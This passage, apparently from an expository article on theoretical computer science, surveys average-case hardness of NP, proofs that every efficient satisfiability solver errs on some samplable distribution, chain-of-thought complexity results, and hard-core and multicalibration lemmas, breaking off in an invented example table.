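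Allowing somewhat more mistakes, but fewer than $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for every ε > 0, would still have an unlikely consequence. The polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that beyond some point further alternations would add no new concepts. Hemaspaandra and Williams also show why this approach can't go much further. If every formula of m bits is padded with about $m^3$ ones, the resulting concept is still NP-complete, but only about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ strings of length n have the right form. A program that always answers "no" is right on all the others, so at length 1,000 it could be wrong on only about a thousand strings.

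### Proofs that cannot work for NP

The obvious way to exclude Heuristica is to find a reduction that decides every formula by querying an algorithm that is only good on average. In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that such a reduction can't exist for NP-complete concepts if it chooses all its queries before seeing any answers and each query, taken by itself, looks like a random input whatever the formula is. Their result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

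Bogdanov and Trevisan summarise the argument, which turns the reduction into a way of proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction asks q questions about an NP concept. A verifier runs it k times with fresh randomness and sends all kq questions to a prover, who must answer them and supply a certificate for every "yes". The verifier knows in advance what share of the answers should be "yes". Since the prover can't fake certificates, the only possible lie is a "no" in place of a "yes", and more than about $q\sqrt{k}$ such lies would leave too few certificates for chance to be a likely explanation. With q = 10 and k = 10,000, roughly 1,000 lies could go unnoticed, and they would spoil at most about a tenth of the runs. The other runs show whether the formula is satisfiable. Unsatisfiability would then have short proofs that a verifier could check with a little fixed information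 for each input length, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended this result to reductions whose queries depend on the formula in any way. Such a reduction must work with every solver whose average error is low enough, including one that is wrong on the queries the reduction makes unusually often. The verifier can therefore treat the answer to those queries as "no". Most of the proof estimates how often such queries occur. The result also covers attempts to base one-way functions or public-key cryptography on an NP-complete concept.

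Two kinds of reduction remain possible. An *adaptive* reduction chooses later questions based on earlier answers, as Ajtai's lattice reductions do. A *non-black-box* reduction uses something about the solver besides its answers, such as its code or speed. Hirahara notes that no known adaptive reduction gets past the barrier, and his own proofs are non-black-box.

Another barrier concerns *relativizing* proofs, which still work if every algorithm gets free access to the same extra subroutine, called an oracle. Most proofs in complexity theory relativize. In 2011, Impagliazzo constructed an oracle with which NP is easy on average but still takes more than $2^{n^{\alpha}}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant α > 0. So no relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP implies that NP is hard on average.

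If NP is hard in the worst case for randomised algorithms, each efficient algorithm errs often on some samplable distribution. This is weaker than average-case hardness because the distribution may differ from one algorithm to the next. Ilango and Lombardi derive average-case hardness from worst-case assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs.

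### Hirahara's theorem and the equivalence of 2026

If some NP concept takes more than $2^{O(n)}$ steps in the worst case, then NP is hard on average. Each n-bit input, with a 1 added in front, is a binary number, and we can encode the input as a string of that many ones. Only one such string exists at each length, so a distribution can give it all the probability at that length, and an algorithm that is good on average must then succeed on every encoded input. The encoded input has length at most $2^{n+1}$, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the encoded inputs would decide the original concept in $2^{O(n)}$ steps, which contradicts the assumption.

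Hirahara's theorem for the polynomial hierarchy needs a weaker assumption. If some concept in the hierarchy takes more than $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps in the worst case, then some concept in the hierarchy is hard on average under a samplable distribution.

The bound comes from applying the hypothetical average-case algorithm to itself about $\varepsilon \log_2 n$ times, for a small constant ε. If its running time is $n^c$, composing that function with itself k times gives $n^{c^k}$. With $k = \varepsilon \log_2 n$,

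$$c^k = n^{\varepsilon \log_2 c}.$$

If ε is chosen so that this exponent is $\sqrt{n}$, the total is $n^{\sqrt n} = 2^{\sqrt n \log_2 n}$, which is below $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ for large n. The calculation requires a fast solver, so a barrier that applies to arbitrary solvers doesn't apply to the proof.

Hirahara proves two related results closer to NP. If a concept whose yes-instances each have exactly one certificate takes more than $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps in the worst case, then NP is hard on average. If any NP concept takes that long, then NP has no algorithms that are fast on average and whose running time on a given input can also be estimated quickly in advance.

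For ordinary satisfiability, the $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ bound is no better than trying all assignments. A formula with $m$ three-literal clauses over about $m$ variables has a length $n$ of about $m \log m$ bits, because each variable's name takes about $\log m$ bits. Trying all assignments takes $2^{O(m)}$ steps, which is $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Hirahara's candidate for a harder problem is to decide, from a function's full truth table, whether a circuit of a given size computes the function. No known algorithm does this in much less than exponential time in the length of the table.

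Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy would require lowering $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ to a polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, prove that this is equivalent to a statement about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that output the string x within t steps. In their probabilistic version, the program may read a random string, and for at least two thirds of all random strings there must be a program of the stated length.

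The equivalence compares two tasks. In both, an algorithm receives x, a length s and a time t, and must distinguish strings that have a program of length s running in time t from strings that have no such program even when slightly more length and more time are allowed. The programs may call a subroutine for some concept in the hierarchy, but the algorithm may not. In the standard-gap task, the time limit rises from t to a polynomial in t. In the mild-gap task, it rises only to t plus a polynomial in the length of x. If x has 100 bits, t is a billion steps and the polynomial is squaring, the standard limit is a billion billion steps and the mild limit is a billion and ten thousand.

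Goldberg and colleagues show that the hierarchy is easy on average if and only if the standard-gap task is easy on every input, and easy in the worst case if and only if the mild-gap task is easy on every input. Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy is therefore equivalent to showing that an efficient algorithm for the standard-gap task yields one for the mild-gap task.

Their proof also suggests what hard instances would look like in such a world. If the standard-gap task is easy, an algorithm can decide x in roughly

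$$2^{\,(\text{time-bounded complexity of } x)\; -\; (\text{unbounded complexity of } x)}$$

steps. A typical random string can't be compressed by much however long the program runs, so the difference is small and the algorithm is fast. It is slow only on strings with a short description that takes very long to unpack, and an efficient sampler will rarely produce one.

Goldberg and colleagues also construct an oracle with which the standard-gap task is easy and the mild-gap task is hard, so no relativizing proof can show that if the first is easy, the second is too. Non-relativizing techniques exist, and Hirahara's 2021 proof uses one. Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy would still leave the question open for NP. The NP question is at least as hard, since a positive answer to it would imply one for the hierarchy.

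### Industrial and random formulas

Modern satisfiability solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, engineers used such solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with three literals per clause and only a few hundred variables. The difficult formulas have close to 4.27 clauses per variable, the threshold at which random formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable.

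Random formulas are provably hard for one large family of solvers. When these solvers report that a formula is unsatisfiable, their search corresponds to a proof in a system called resolution, which repeatedly combines two clauses that disagree on one variable into a new clause. Unsatisfiable random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always require resolution proofs of exponential length. Algorithms designed for random formulas can do better, but none is provably efficient at every ratio.

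Hemaspaandra and Williams offer two possible explanations for why industrial formulas are easier, one of which is that the formulas are compressible. A program usually produces them from a modular design, so the same pieces of logic recur, and a small circuit could generate all the clauses. But compressibility alone can't make a formula easy, because Aaronson's pigeon formulas are highly compressible and still need exponentially long resolution proofs. And if a fast algorithm existed for all highly compressible formulas, NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, would equal EXP, which most theorists doubt.

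The other explanation is that industrial formulas are close to an easy special case. One such case is formulas with at most two literals per clause, which a fast algorithm can solve. If fixing 20 well-chosen variables turned a formula into that case, a solver could try all roughly one million settings of those variables and solve each resulting formula quickly.

Hemaspaandra and Williams present both explanations as open theses, not theorems, about the formulas that people produce in practice, and invite readers to refute them. A natural formula that is easy for solvers but can't be compressed would count against the first. The only natural incompressible formulas they could think of encode the factoring of large numbers, and those are hard for solvers.

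## Why an efficient solver is tied to an input distribution

A solver can do well on industrial formulas and badly on random ones. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) prove in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if NP is hard in the worst case, then for every efficient satisfiability solver there is a samplable distribution on which that solver often errs. A distribution is samplable if an efficient algorithm can generate instances from it. The result rules out a world they call Super-Heuristica, where NP is hard in the worst case but one efficient solver does well on every samplable distribution. Super-Heuristica would be more convenient than Heuristica, where each distribution may need its own solver, because a new problem would only need translating into a formula, wherever its instances came from.

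For deterministic solvers, the theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP. It then gives every polynomial-time solver B a samplable distribution D with

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}\big[B(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{6} \quad \text{for infinitely many lengths } n,$$

so no such solver can be right more than 5/6 of the time on every samplable distribution. For solvers that toss coins, Gutfreund and colleagues assume that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve NP either, and the limit on accuracy rises to 97/100. Both limits carry over to every other NP-complete concept, because translating the bad formulas into instances of that concept produces another samplable distribution.

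### How a solver helps to find its own errors

The proof first turns B, which only answers yes or no, into a procedure S that searches for a satisfying assignment. S asks B whether the whole formula is satisfiable and stops if the answer is no. Otherwise it sets the first variable to false and then to true, asks B about both resulting formulas, and continues with one for which B answers yes. Once every variable has a value, S checks the values in the original formula, so it never reports an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula, though it can miss one that does.

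The search can also get stuck halfway. Consider two formulas with two variables each:

$$F = (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$$

$$G = (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$$

F is satisfiable, for example with x false and y true. G is unsatisfiable, because its clauses rule out all four assignments. Suppose that B gives the same three answers for both formulas:

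| Question to B | B's answer | Correct answer for F | Correct answer for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole formula satisfiable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it satisfiable with x set to false? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it satisfiable with x set to true? | No | Yes | No |

B's answers contradict each other, since any satisfying assignment must set x to one of the two values. For F, B is wrong about both shorter formulas, and for G it is wrong about the whole formula. S can't distinguish these cases, so it outputs all three formulas, at least one of which B misjudges. If B keeps answering yes until every variable has a value and the resulting expression is false, S outputs only that expression, which B has misjudged.

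To use S in this way, we need a satisfiable formula on which it fails. If P ≠ NP, such formulas exist at infinitely many lengths, because otherwise S, which is efficient, would decide satisfiability. Trying all formulas would take exponentially long, so Gutfreund and colleagues use B to help find one. They write the claim "there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S finds no assignment" as a formula $\Phi_n$.

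They can do this because the claim has a short certificate, namely x and an assignment that satisfies it. A checker can substitute the assignment into x, then run S on x to confirm that S fails. Since both steps take polynomial time, the translation behind Cook's theorem turns the claim into a formula $\Phi_n$ of polynomial length. $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true, and any assignment that satisfies it encodes the missed formula x. The simpler claim "B errs on some formula of length n" wouldn't work, because B might err only by answering yes on unsatisfiable formulas, and there is no known short certificate for that kind of error.

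Now take a length n at which $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable, and run S on $\Phi_n$:

- If B answers no about $\Phi_n$, then B has misjudged $\Phi_n$.
- If B answers yes but the search gets stuck, S outputs at most three formulas, and B misjudges at least one of them.
- If the search succeeds, the assignment contains a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. Running S on x must therefore end with B answering no about x, which is an error, or with the search getting stuck and producing at most three formulas as before.

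In each case the procedure produces at most three formulas, and B misjudges at least one of them. Because $\Phi_n$ is much longer than n, Gutfreund and colleagues have to account for the formulas' lengths when turning them into a distribution. To output formulas of length m, their sampler runs the procedure once with n = m and once with the smaller n for which $\Phi_n$, after padding, has length m. It keeps the formulas of length m, of which there are at most six, and outputs one of them at random. At infinitely many lengths, B misjudges at least one of the formulas it keeps, which gives the error of 1/6.

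The guaranteed error is lower for randomised solvers because such a solver can toss a coin on a formula it can't decide and be right about half the time. The two possible lengths halve the error again, to about 1/6 · 1/2 · 1/2, or 4%, which Gutfreund and colleagues round down to 3%. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised it to 1/3 − ε for any ε > 0. Letting the sampler output formulas of varying length brings the error to nearly 1/6, and choosing the three formulas with unequal probabilities doubles that.

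Suppose the solver gives its usual answer in 75% of runs on one of the three formulas and in every run on the other two. If the sampler outputs that formula with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, the solver errs 37.5% of the time, whichever of its three usual answers is wrong. If the solver gives its usual answer less than two thirds of the time on some formula, the sampler can always output that formula, and the solver will err at least a third of the time whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Vereshchagin left open whether the error can reach 1/2, where the solver would do no better than guessing.

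The sampler produces formulas that the solver gets wrong, but it doesn't show which ones they are. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a satisfiable formula together with an assignment that the solver fails to find, so that anyone could confirm the failure. Vereshchagin cites a later result that provides a dream-breaker for solvers that search for assignments. The result assumes only that NP is hard for randomised algorithms, and the dream-breaker succeeds with probability close to 1 at infinitely many lengths.

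### Each solver has its own bad distribution

The theorem is weaker than average-case hardness because of the order of its quantifiers. Compare

$$\forall\, \text{solver } B \;\; \exists\, \text{distribution } D: \; B \text{ errs often on } D$$

$$\exists\, \text{distribution } D \;\; \forall\, \text{solver } B: \; B \text{ errs often on } D$$

Gutfreund and colleagues prove the upper line. The lower line, average-case hardness, remains open even assuming P ≠ NP. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma (2006), in *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity*, describe the difference as a game in which one player proposes a solver and the other a distribution. The theorem shows that the distribution player wins when moving second, after seeing the solver, whereas average-case hardness would require that player to win when moving first.

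The bad distribution for B consists largely of formulas about B's own computation, and another solver may handle those well. Running both solvers and answering "satisfiable" whenever either finds an assignment would avoid many of B's errors, but the combination would still be an efficient solver, so it would have a bad distribution of its own. The same applies to a network after another round of training on its known failures. The theorem doesn't rule out errors becoming rarer with each round on the inputs people care about.

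Gutfreund and colleagues construct one distribution that is bad for every efficient solver, but sampling from it takes more than polynomial time because it must work against solvers with arbitrarily large polynomial running times. The sampler picks a program at random from a slowly growing list, runs it and outputs whatever formula it prints. For any given solver, the list eventually includes a program that makes the solver err at least 3% of the time. If the list has 1,000 programs, the sampler picks that one once in 1,000 tries on average, so the guaranteed error rate is only 0.003%.

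Even the sampler for a single solver takes longer than the solver, because it runs the solver on a formula that encodes the solver's computation. If B takes $n^2$ steps, $\Phi_n$ has length at least about $n^2$, and B takes about $n^4$ steps to answer one question about it. At n = 1,000, that is a trillion steps instead of a million. Cryptography instead needs instances that are quick to generate but slow to solve.

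The proof also works only for efficient solvers, since a formula of polynomial length can't encode an exponentially long computation. This restriction lets it avoid the barrier that Bogdanov and Trevisan proved for reductions that must work with arbitrary solvers. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma show that a reduction that works with arbitrary solvers and fixes its questions in advance could achieve the same result only if every unsatisfiable formula had a proof that circuits of slightly more than polynomial size could check. Most theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof.

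### Trained networks and small circuits

Networks trained separately for each input length form a family of circuits, so a theorem about programs doesn't cover them. In *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta prove a theorem that applies to circuits at a single input length n. If no circuit with $n^{k+2}$ gates decides satisfiability for all formulas of length n, then there is a list of polynomially many satisfiable formulas of that length such that every circuit with $n^k$ gates is wrong about at least one of them. They assume that a circuit outputs a satisfying assignment whenever it answers yes, so it can err only by answering no on a satisfiable formula.

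They build the list one formula at a time. At each stage, they consider all circuits with $n^k$ gates that are right about every formula on the list so far. They pick 36n of these at random and combine them into a larger circuit that takes their majority vote. The larger circuit has at most $n^{k+2}$ gates, so by assumption it misses some satisfiable formula. For at least one choice of the 36n circuits, a third or more of the remaining circuits miss that formula too. Adding it to the list eliminates them, and the process continues until no circuits are left.

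Suppose the formulas have 1,000 bits and the circuits have a million two-input gates. Describing a gate takes about 43 bits, so there are at most about $2^{43{,}000{,}000}$ such circuits, and eliminating a third of the remaining circuits in each round takes about 74 million rounds. The list is tiny compared with the number of possible formulas, and drawing formulas from it at random gives one distribution on which all these circuits err. But the guaranteed error is only one in 74 million, and finding the list this way requires a perfect satisfiability solver.

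Atserias (2005), in *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries*, found that the solver under attack can replace the perfect one. His procedure builds majority circuits in a similar way. For each circuit, it constructs a formula that is satisfiable if the circuit is wrong about some formula of length n, and uses the solver to search for a satisfying assignment. It records every formula it queries and every counterexample it finds. If any of the solver's answers was wrong, the record contains the misjudged formula. If all of them were right, every circuit of the solver's size, including the solver itself, is wrong on at least one of the counterexamples. The only other possibility is that the procedure produces a small circuit that decides satisfiability at that length, which can't happen at every large length if satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits.

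If satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, one efficient program can find errors in any family of small circuits. The program requires the circuits' size but not their gates, because it only queries them, much as someone can query a commercial language model without access to its weights. The guarantee is weaker than that of Gutfreund and colleagues, because the program outputs a random formula from its record, which may be long. The probability of an error is at least one over some polynomial, at infinitely many input lengths.

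These proofs don't give a practical way to break a particular network. The programs of Gutfreund and colleagues and of Atserias give the solver formulas much longer than n, so they need a solver that accepts inputs of every length, or a family of circuits with one for each length. An actual transformer has a fixed context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example). A formula describing one pass through a trillion-parameter network would have more than a hundred trillion clauses, since even a 16-bit multiplication takes hundreds of gates, so it would be too long for the network to read. Atserias's program would also take far too much computation, because it would have to handle circuits as large as the network it attacks.

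The result of Fortnow and colleagues applies at one fixed input length, but it rests on an unproven assumption about larger circuits and gives no efficient way to find the list. In practice, people search for errors by other means, such as training an opponent against a fixed network. Researchers found losing positions for strong Go programs this way. The theorems give reason to expect that a targeted search can succeed where tests on the usual inputs find few errors, but they give no estimate of how long the search will take.

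### Longer reasoning and tools

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can decide more concepts when they may write even slightly more intermediate steps before answering. For any reasonable bound $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers that may write on the order of $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps can decide some concepts that transformers limited to the order of $r(n)$ steps can't. For example, some concepts can be decided with $n^{2.1}$ steps but not with $n^2$.

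The proof starts from earlier results by Merrill and Sabharwal that relate a transformer's reasoning steps to the running time of an ordinary program. A transformer can reproduce r(n) steps of a program by writing about r(n) tokens, and a program can simulate r(n) reasoning steps in roughly $r(n)^2 + n^2$ steps. The square comes from attention, which can use all earlier tokens to produce each new one. Since programs can decide more concepts when they have more time, these simulations already show that raising r(n) to the ninth power lets transformers decide more concepts.

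Le and colleagues lower the exponent from nine to $1+\varepsilon$ by adding filler symbols to the inputs, so that the same computation takes fewer steps relative to the input's length. If going from $r(n)$ to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps added no concepts, this trick would show that going to $r(n)^{1+2\varepsilon}$ added none either. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the result for the ninth power. The proof's model uses an idealised form of attention and numerical precision that grows logarithmically, so the theorem doesn't measure how much a given language model gains from longer reasoning.

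The same simulations limit the gain, because an ordinary program can reproduce $n^2$ reasoning steps in roughly $n^4$ steps. A model with polynomially long reasoning is therefore still an efficient solver, and the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues applies to it. If the network may differ for each input length, Atserias's theorem applies instead. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that even two-layer transformers with polynomially many steps can simulate any polynomial-size circuit.

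Some newer designs run the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that these looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that written reasoning allows with the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number grows only logarithmically. Each iteration is put to better use, but a polynomial number of iterations still takes polynomial time. With no limit on steps, transformers can carry out any computation a computer can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that this holds even for transformers that an idealised learning procedure could find from all inputs of some length. Such a transformer could decide satisfiability by trying every assignment, but this would take time exponential in the number of variables.

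Tools have a similar effect. A network that can run a conventional satisfiability program for one minute will correctly label many formulas that it couldn't label alone, including large industrial ones. If the program's time limit grows polynomially with the formula, the network and the program together are again one efficient solver with its own bad distribution. The same is true of a network that samples many answers and takes a vote. On the worst formulas, even large increases in computation may not help much. With Schöning's method, for example, a thousand times as much computation allows only about 24 more variables.

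### A dispute about learning human behaviour

So far the question has been whether a good solver exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) ask instead whether training could produce a system with human-like cognition, and claim to prove that this is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented. According to their proof, the engineer's problem is still NP-hard. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

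In the formal version, the engineer can draw samples from a distribution D over pairs of a situation and a behaviour. The task is to find a program A of limited length such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \text{ suits situation } s\big] \;\ge\; \text{chance} + \varepsilon(n),$$

where chance is the share of all behaviours that suit the situation. The margin ε(n) can be as small as one over a polynomial. If 5 of 100 behaviours suit every situation, for example, A only has to choose a suitable one slightly more than 5% of the time. The engineer's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with a probability that isn't negligible.

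The proof relies on a problem that Hirahara showed to be intractable. The task is to tell, from samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or every short program does hardly better than a coin toss. A learning method that met the engineer's standard would make this easy. One could train it on some of the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A result clearly better than chance would show that the labels are predictable.

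Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for every samplable distribution. Some of these distributions take their labels from a cryptographic hash function, and no efficient method is expected to predict those labels. A method could fail on these distributions and still learn human behaviour.

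Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well with photographs in place of situations. It would then show that no method can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks have learned to do this. It would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two literals per clause, which would make it easy.

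Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions can only make the engineer's task easier, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data does make the task easier, but having to cope with arbitrary distributions may make it much harder, and the proof doesn't show that the two effects balance out. He also considers repairing the argument by appealing to people's ability to follow algorithms, which perhaps makes some human behaviour as hard to predict as the output of an arbitrary program. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include the intermediate steps they write down, learning may become easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key for a cipher, prediction is impossible because of the missing information, which has little to do with cognition.

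Guerzhoy is right about the gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that every efficient learning method fails on some samplable distribution, but that distribution can depend on the method, as in the theorem about satisfiability solvers. The proof doesn't establish that a given method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, either. To settle the question mathematically, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely, which nobody has done, and account for each method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learned to classify photographs partly because their structure suits natural images.

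## What a network can hold in place of a hard concept

Suppose that every network of a certain size mislabels at least 5% of the formulas drawn from a fixed distribution. The networks needn't all fail on the same formulas, since one might do badly on long formulas and another on short ones. In *Hard-core distributions for somewhat hard problems* (1995), Impagliazzo proved that there is nevertheless a single sizeable set of formulas, the *hard core*, on which every sufficiently smaller network does little better than guessing.

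### One set that defeats every smaller network

If every circuit of a given size errs on at least a share δ of inputs, Impagliazzo's hard core contains a share δ of all inputs. Holenstein (2004), in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, doubled this to 2δ. Let L be the concept, and let the inputs be uniformly random strings of n bits. Suppose that for some s far below $2^n$, every circuit C′ with s gates satisfies

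$$\Pr_{x}\big[C'(x) = L(x)\big] \le 1 - \delta.$$

Then for any γ between 0 and 1, there is a set H containing at least a share 2δ of all inputs, such that every circuit C with about $\gamma^2 s/(32n)$ gates satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \in H}\big[C(x) = L(x)\big] < \frac{1+\gamma}{2}.$$

An error of 5% therefore gives a hard core of at least 10%. Nobody can guarantee a larger one from the same assumption, because a circuit that guesses on 10% of inputs and is right on the rest has an error of exactly 5%.

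The bound on H applies only to circuits much smaller than the original ones. For 1,000-bit inputs and an accuracy below 51% on H, γ is 0.02 and the formula divides the circuit size by 80 million. If every circuit with $10^{15}$ gates errs on at least 5% of inputs, then circuits with up to about 12 million gates are right on less than 51% of H. A circuit with $10^{15}$ gates may do far better on H and make most of its errors elsewhere.

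Some of this loss is unavoidable. In *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) prove that for some functions the size must fall by a factor of order $1/\gamma^2$. They first consider a simpler setting where a rule's size is the number of input bits it reads and the concept is "most of these k bits are 1". Any rule that reads only half the bits is right on less than 80% of inputs. Yet on every set that contains a fixed share of all inputs, some single bit agrees with the majority more than half the time, by a margin of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about one percentage point for 10,000 bits. So no such set is a hard core with that margin, even for rules that read one bit. A counting argument extends the result to circuits but does not identify a particular function for which it holds.

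The lemma also holds for distributions that aren't uniform. The hard core is then a distribution too, and the original distribution gives every input at least 2δ times the probability that the hard core gives it. This is the domination condition Levin used for reductions. The lemma is difficult to apply in practice because nobody can yet prove its premise, that every network of a realistic size errs on 5% of some distribution of formulas. The failures of trained networks don't establish it.

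### The proof by boosting

In machine learning, boosting combines many classifiers, each slightly better than chance, into one accurate classifier. Klivans and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, showed that Impagliazzo's proof is a boosting algorithm. The proof starts by assuming that there is no hard core. Then, for any weighting spread over at least 5% of all inputs, some small circuit is right on at least 51% of the inputs by weight.

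The algorithm first gives all inputs equal weight and picks a small circuit that is right 51% of the time. It then lowers the weight of inputs that the chosen circuits get right by a clear margin, picks another small circuit that does well under the new weights, and repeats. In the weighting that Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012) give in *Lecture 21*, an input keeps its full weight of 1 if most of the chosen circuits get it wrong. As correct votes pull ahead of wrong ones, the weight falls steadily, reaching zero at a lead of $1/(\gamma\delta)$ votes, where γ is the advantage over a coin flip. With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that lead is 2,000 votes.

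The algorithm stops when the total weight drops below 5% of its starting value. Every input that the majority gets wrong still has full weight, so the majority vote errs on less than 5% of inputs. Since the majority vote is itself a circuit, this contradicts the original assumption. As Klivans and Servedio explain, Impagliazzo proved that the process takes at most on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\delta^2)$ rounds, or 4 million in this example. The combined circuit contains one small circuit for each round, so the lemma limits only circuits much smaller than the combined one.

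Holenstein gets the larger set by replacing the majority vote with a rule that tosses a biased coin when the vote is close. If a collection of circuits beats chance on average on every set of 10% of inputs, the rule can be tuned to be right more than half the time on the 10% where the smallest share of circuits is right, and always right on the other 90%. Its total error is then below 5%.

### A function that passes the same tests

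The hard-core lemma describes where small networks fail, but not what they can compute there instead. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*, proved a *regularity lemma* that helps with this. Write g(x) = 1 if x is a yes-instance of the concept and g(x) = 0 otherwise. Choose a distribution, a tolerance ε and a class F of tests, such as all circuits up to some size, with outputs between 0 and 1. There is then a fairly simple function h, also with values between 0 and 1, such that for every test f in F,

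$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,h(x)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose f outputs 1 on formulas with some feature and 0 on all others. The condition then compares the fraction of formulas with the feature that are satisfiable to the average of h over the same formulas. If 10% of formulas have the feature and ε = 0.001, the two numbers differ by at most one percentage point, but if only one formula in 1,000 has it, the same ε allows them to differ by any amount.

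The function h can be a poor classifier. If half of all formulas are satisfiable and no test in F can predict which ones, the constant 1/2 meets the condition. Trevisan and colleagues stress that h may make many mistakes, but that the tests can't distinguish the inputs it gets wrong from those it gets right.

One of their proofs builds h in much the same way as boosting builds a classifier. In a simplified version, start with h = 1/2 everywhere. If some test f finds that g exceeds h by more than ε on average, replace h with h + εf, and if it finds the opposite, subtract εf instead. Values that leave the range from 0 to 1 go back to the nearest end of it. In the first case the mean squared difference between g and h changes as follows:

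$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2] - 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[(g-h)f] + \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] < \mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2] - \varepsilon^2.$$

The difference starts at 1/4 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. For ε = 0.01 that is 2,500. If each test has a million gates, h needs up to about 2.5 billion gates, plus some for combining the tests. So h is larger than any of the tests it passes, but it is "simple" in that its size depends on the tests and the tolerance, and hardly at all on the concept's complexity.

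The simulator can't in general be smaller than the tests it has to pass. Trevisan and colleagues consider a concept g that a circuit slightly larger than size S can compute, but that has a correlation of at most 0.1 with every circuit of size S. A family of hash functions contains such a concept. A simulator h of size S would fail when g itself is the test, because g has a correlation of 1 with itself and at most 0.1 with h.

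This counterexample works by fixing S first and then choosing a concept slightly beyond it. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) avoid the problem by letting the size limit on the tests depend on the concept, below a bound that is the same for all concepts. They prove that every concept then has a polynomial-size simulator that passes even tests polynomially larger than itself, for a tolerance that doesn't shrink as inputs grow.

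### What the network can know about a hard-core formula

A simulator can be right on average over every group that the tests recognise and still give bad probabilities. If no test can tell two halves of the formulas apart, the simulator might give 90% to one half and 10% to the other, even though 50% of the formulas in each half are satisfiable. *Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring the simulator to also be right on average among the inputs in each group that receive the same probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for fair prediction, where the tests pick out groups of people and the concept is an outcome such as having a disease.

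Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, apply it to the hard-core lemma. A circuit that uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ copies of the tests can sort all inputs into on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ groups. In each group P that isn't very small, with $v_P$ as the share of yes-instances,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in P}[f(x)\,(g(x) - v_P)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

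The tests cannot distinguish the labels within a group from tosses of one biased coin. An earlier proof that also divided the inputs into groups needed a circuit of size exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. The newer algorithms avoid this exponential size by merging groups as well as splitting them.

In an invented example, a network sorts formulas into three such groups. The last two columns are shares of all formulas.

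| Group | Share of all formulas | Satisfiable within the group | Errors if the network gives the majority answer | Size of the hard core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 0% | none |
| B | 40% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
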